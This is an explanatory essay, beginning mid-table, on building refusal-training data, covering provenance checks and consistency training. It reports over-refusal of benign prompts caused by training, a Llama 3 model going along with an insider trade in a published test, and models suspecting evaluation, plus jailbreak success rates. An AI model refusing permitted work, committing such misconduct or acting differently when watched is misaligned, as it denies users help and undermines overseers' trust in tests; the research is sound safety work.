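| OR-Bench | about 600 | 80,000 | 0 | 0 |
| WildJailbreak | 132,778 | 128,756 | 0 | 0 |
| WildGuardMix, standalone training prompts | 23,870 | 21,858 | 944 | 944 |
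| ToxicChat | none | none | some | most |

XSTest, OR-Bench and ToxicChat were built to test models, so they didn't need to be balanced for training. WildJailbreak takes its jailbreak tricks from real chat logs, but language models wrote its prompts by applying those tricks to requests that GPT-4 had written.

WildGuardMix is the only one of the five with all four combinations. Rao, Han and colleagues (*WildGuard*, 2024) built it to train a moderation model, which labels prompts and responses but doesn't talk to users. The table leaves out the dataset's prompts that come with responses, as well as 1,167 prompts from a part of the training set that covers kinds of response an early version of the model mislabelled.

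*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes separate filters that Anthropic trained to guard its models. According to López-Ávila and colleagues, this approach generates both permitted and restricted examples, so the two kinds may share a style. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Persic and colleagues tested a successor with human red-teamers and monitored classifiers on real traffic. Such monitoring could reveal false alarms on ordinary users that generated tests miss, but it may not reveal harmful requests that the filter misses.

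### What a few real prompts can do

The 1,888 real prompts are only about 2% of the training items in WildGuardMix. When Rao and colleagues trained their model without them, its F1 score on ToxicChat fell by 10.3 points. (F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a classifier flags with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful.) On their own test set of model-written prompts, the score for detecting harmful prompts fell from 88.9 to 88.7.

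The average across five public benchmarks fell by 2.2 points, or 11 in total, so ToxicChat accounts for nearly all of the loss. Testing on only the other four would have shown almost none of it. The result is encouraging for a developer with only a few hundred real prompts. Still, half of the missing prompts were benign, so we can't tell how much the harmful half contributed. ToxicChat and the added prompts also both come from users of public chatbots, who may write alike.

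### Finding real harmful requests

If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a developer must read about 200,000 randomly sampled requests to find 200 harmful ones. At a minute each, that takes more than 3,300 hours.

Users also have to agree to their prompts being used. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 partly on data from users who had opted in, and the employee outside her manager's office is unlikely to be one of them. A request that mentions Maria and the HR files also affects people who never used the chatbot and couldn't consent. Deleting every personal detail would protect them, but it would also remove what makes the prompt look real, and sometimes the evidence of harm. Replacing names, places and employers with invented ones preserves more of that information.

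Then someone has to label the requests. Rao and colleagues asked three people to judge each prompt in their test set. Their agreement on whether a prompt was harmful, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Those prompts came from a pipeline designed to produce harmful or benign requests. Real requests are probably harder to label, because people leave out the facts that would settle the question. Labellers need an "unclear" option, and since an error in this combination counts five times, it makes sense to leave unclear requests out of the refusal set.

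### The selection problem

Developers usually use a classifier to pick out candidates so they don't have to read 200,000 requests. But a classifier trained on harmful prompts written for a dataset finds the real requests that resemble those prompts, and can miss harmful requests that don't.

Suppose a log contains 1,000 harmful requests, of which 200 sound like a tester's and 800 don't. The classifier catches 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. It returns 180 + 80 = 260 requests, and 69% of them sound like a tester's, compared with 20% of the harmful requests in the log. The developer has nominally filled the fourth combination, but mostly with the prompts most similar to those already in the first.

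Rao and colleagues labelled the real prompts in WildGuardMix with OpenAI's Moderation API, which flags unsafe text. In the same paper, the API scores an F1 of 25.4 on ToxicChat, compared with 70.8 for their finished model. So the 944 prompts labelled harmful are ones that a weak detector could recognise. Some of the 944 labelled benign may well be harmful requests that the API missed, and training on those would teach a model to let them through.

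*WildTeaming at Scale* has a partial remedy. The API sometimes misses subtle requests, so the researchers also kept conversations in which it had flagged only the chatbot's reply, since a reply can be explicit about something the user only hinted at. They then ran the prompts through a lightly trained model and kept those whose responses a second classifier labelled harmful. This widens the search, but neither check would flag a polite explanation of how to open a filing cabinet.

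A better sample would include requests from the whole range of classifier scores, all labelled by people. The developer can read, say, every request with a high score and one in 100 with a low score, then give each harmful request in the low-scoring group a weight of 100. This weighting corrects the proportions but is very noisy, for the reasons given above. It may be more practical to find requests through several unrelated methods, such as user reports or investigations of abusive accounts, so that the dataset doesn't leave out everything that one classifier misses.

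### Checking for provenance

A developer can run three inexpensive checks before training the model.

A classifier trained on word counts can test whether testers' prompts are distinguishable from real users' prompts. The test is run once on only harmful prompts and once on only benign ones, so that the classifier can't use harm as a clue. A score near chance means that individual words don't identify the source, though sentence structure still might. The test is impossible with mixed-source pairs, where each label has only one source, and that is already a bad sign because the source predicts the label. In a crossed dataset, where each source supplies both labels, the two sources should look different, so a high score is fine as long as the difference doesn't predict the label.

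**How well does provenance predict harm?** Give a classifier nothing but each prompt's source. Plain accuracy is misleading here. In the example with 200 real harmful prompts, guessing "harmful" for every tester's prompt and "benign" for every real one is right for 2,000 of 3,200 prompts, but so is guessing "benign" every time. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on harmful and benign prompts, shows the problem:

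(1,000 / 1,200 + 1,000 / 2,000) / 2 = 67%

With the weight of 5 it falls to 50%, which is chance.

The same calculation for WildGuardMix gives a balanced accuracy of about 62% when guessing whether a prompt is harmful from its source alone. The dataset's real prompts are evenly split between harmful and benign, but 60% of its model-written prompts are harmful, compared with 22% of those written by human annotators. A developer should therefore treat model-written and annotator-written prompts as separate sources, and run the same check on length, sentence type and whether anyone edited the prompt.

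Training a small model without one source and then testing it on that source shows whether the result holds for a new source. Fomin's malicious-prompt probes did noticeably worse on this kind of test than on held-out prompts from familiar datasets. The test requires at least two teams of testers and two sets of logs, because leaving out the only source of real prompts would also leave out two combinations. The omitted source must also be separate from the training data. López-Ávila and colleagues tested on pairs built from an earlier collection of prompts, but the same generator had made both these and the training pairs, and they hadn't finished checking for near-duplicates of the training data.

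Passing all three checks shows only that the obvious clues are gone, so comparing refusal rates across the four combinations after training is still necessary.

### Training for the same response to both wordings

Consistency training addresses wording directly by training the model to respond the same way to two wordings of the same request.

In the scoring model with the combined feature c, switching a request from natural to artificial wording changes its score by w_a + w_c if the request is harmful and by w_a if it is benign. Making both changes zero forces w_a and w_c to zero, which removes both the shortcut and the conjunction rule. The pairs have to include benign requests because, with harmful ones alone, w_a = 1 and w_c = −1 would also make the score change zero, and the model would lean towards refusing every artificial-looking benign prompt.

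*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this method on three other problems: jailbreaks, missing safety warnings, and sycophancy, where a model gives a wrong answer because the user suggested it.

The method uses two copies of a model. A frozen "teacher" sees the prompt that brings out good behaviour, such as a plain harmful request that it refuses. The "student" sees the altered prompt, such as the same request disguised as a film script, and writes a response. For each token y_t, a word or part of a word, the method calculates

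δ_t = log P_student(y_t | altered prompt, response so far) − log P_teacher(y_t | plain prompt, response so far)

A large positive δ_t means the student sampled a token to which the teacher assigns a low probability. Training lowers the average of δ_t until the student responds to the altered prompt much as the teacher responds to the plain one. Because the student keeps generating new responses, it trains on its own current mistakes. In earlier consistency training, the student imitated a fixed set of the teacher's responses.

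On sycophancy, models adopted the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after the older method and 8.1% after the new one. For jailbreaks, Han and colleagues trained on 100 harmful requests and tested on 100 others. Attacks from the same public collection worked on 32% to 38% of the test requests before training, at most 4% after the older method and at most 1% after the new one.

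The gap was wider when each defended model faced an attacker model trained specifically against it. The new method blocked about 99% of these attacks. Han and colleagues report 87% for the older method in their abstract, but their detailed results imply about 95%. The attacker succeeded on roughly 12% of requests for one model and 4% for another. The older method also damaged one model, gpt-oss-20b, so badly that it scored in single digits on tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following. The new method preserved much more of that model's ability, though each training step takes more computation.

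The jailbreak pairs were all harmful, so they have the gap that the scoring model shows to be a risk. Han and colleagues report that the older method caused much more over-refusal in gpt-oss-20b. Gupta and colleagues likewise had to add benign prompts with suspicious framing after training on jailbreaks alone.

None of these experiments compared a tester's wording with a real user's, but the method could be adapted. For a harmful request, the teacher would get the wording that the model refuses, probably the tester's. For a benign request, it would get the wording that the model answers, probably the user's. Giving the teacher the wrong wording would train the student to repeat the error instead of correcting it. If the model answers both wordings of a harmful request, neither gives the student a refusal to learn from.

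The two wordings also need to make the same request. The traveller's message makes it clear whose cabinet it is, but a bare command to open a locked cabinet doesn't, so training the model to treat the two identically would teach it to ignore ownership.

### Published wordings

Using several wordings also protects against a model learning one wording too well. One widely circulated safety test casts a model as a trader under pressure to use inside information. When testers compared the published text with 200 rewordings, a Llama 3 model went along with the insider trade in more than 85% of runs on the exact text, but in only about 1% on much shorter versions. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every version.

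This fits the idea that models can memorise a published prompt along with a response to it, which here would be the wrong one. But rewordings of about the same length as the original also raised the rate of misconduct, so length or detail may explain much of the difference. The cause is unknown, but a developer who tested only the published text would have learned little about how the model treats insider trading in general. Some wordings of each request should stay out of training, and some should stay unpublished.

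### Realistic prompts or no test-like prompts

One of two approaches to prompts that look like tests is to make training prompts more realistic. Rao and colleagues give the usual reason, acknowledging that synthetic data may not match what people type and that their real prompts are too few to cover every situation. If harmful prompts look like real usage, the model practises on the requests that matter and can't rely on an artificial look to recognise them.

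The other approach would keep test-like prompts out of training. Anthropic left scenarios that tempt a model into serious misconduct out of Claude Opus 4.5's training, though it still included user requests where an unethical option would be convenient. A model trained on such scenarios may learn what they look like and how to behave in them, and similar tests would then be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Making the tests more realistic could make this worse, because a model trained on very realistic tests might become suspicious of ordinary users.

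Claude Opus 4.5 still suspected it was being tested, but the suspicion seemed to affect its behaviour less than in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.5's internal signs of evaluation awareness, misaligned behaviour increased only slightly and in a few settings. Anthropic judged this effect noticeably weaker than in Sonnet 4.5, but warned that the two experiments weren't directly comparable. Suppressing random features sometimes had a similar effect.

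The disagreement is about what a model learns from test-like prompts. If it learns to refuse them, benign prompts that look the same will correct this, and the developer should keep both kinds. If it only gets better at recognising tests, benign twins won't help, because they are more examples of what a test looks like.

Removing all the testers' prompts would be a large loss for refusal training. In the example above, it would leave 200 harmful requests and give the model no practice with blunt commands, which real people also type. Anthropic's change concerned a narrower kind of scenario that resembled its own evaluations. A developer can partly follow both schools by training on testers' prompts in matched pairs, adding as many real harmful requests as possible, and reserving whole families of test scenarios for evaluation.
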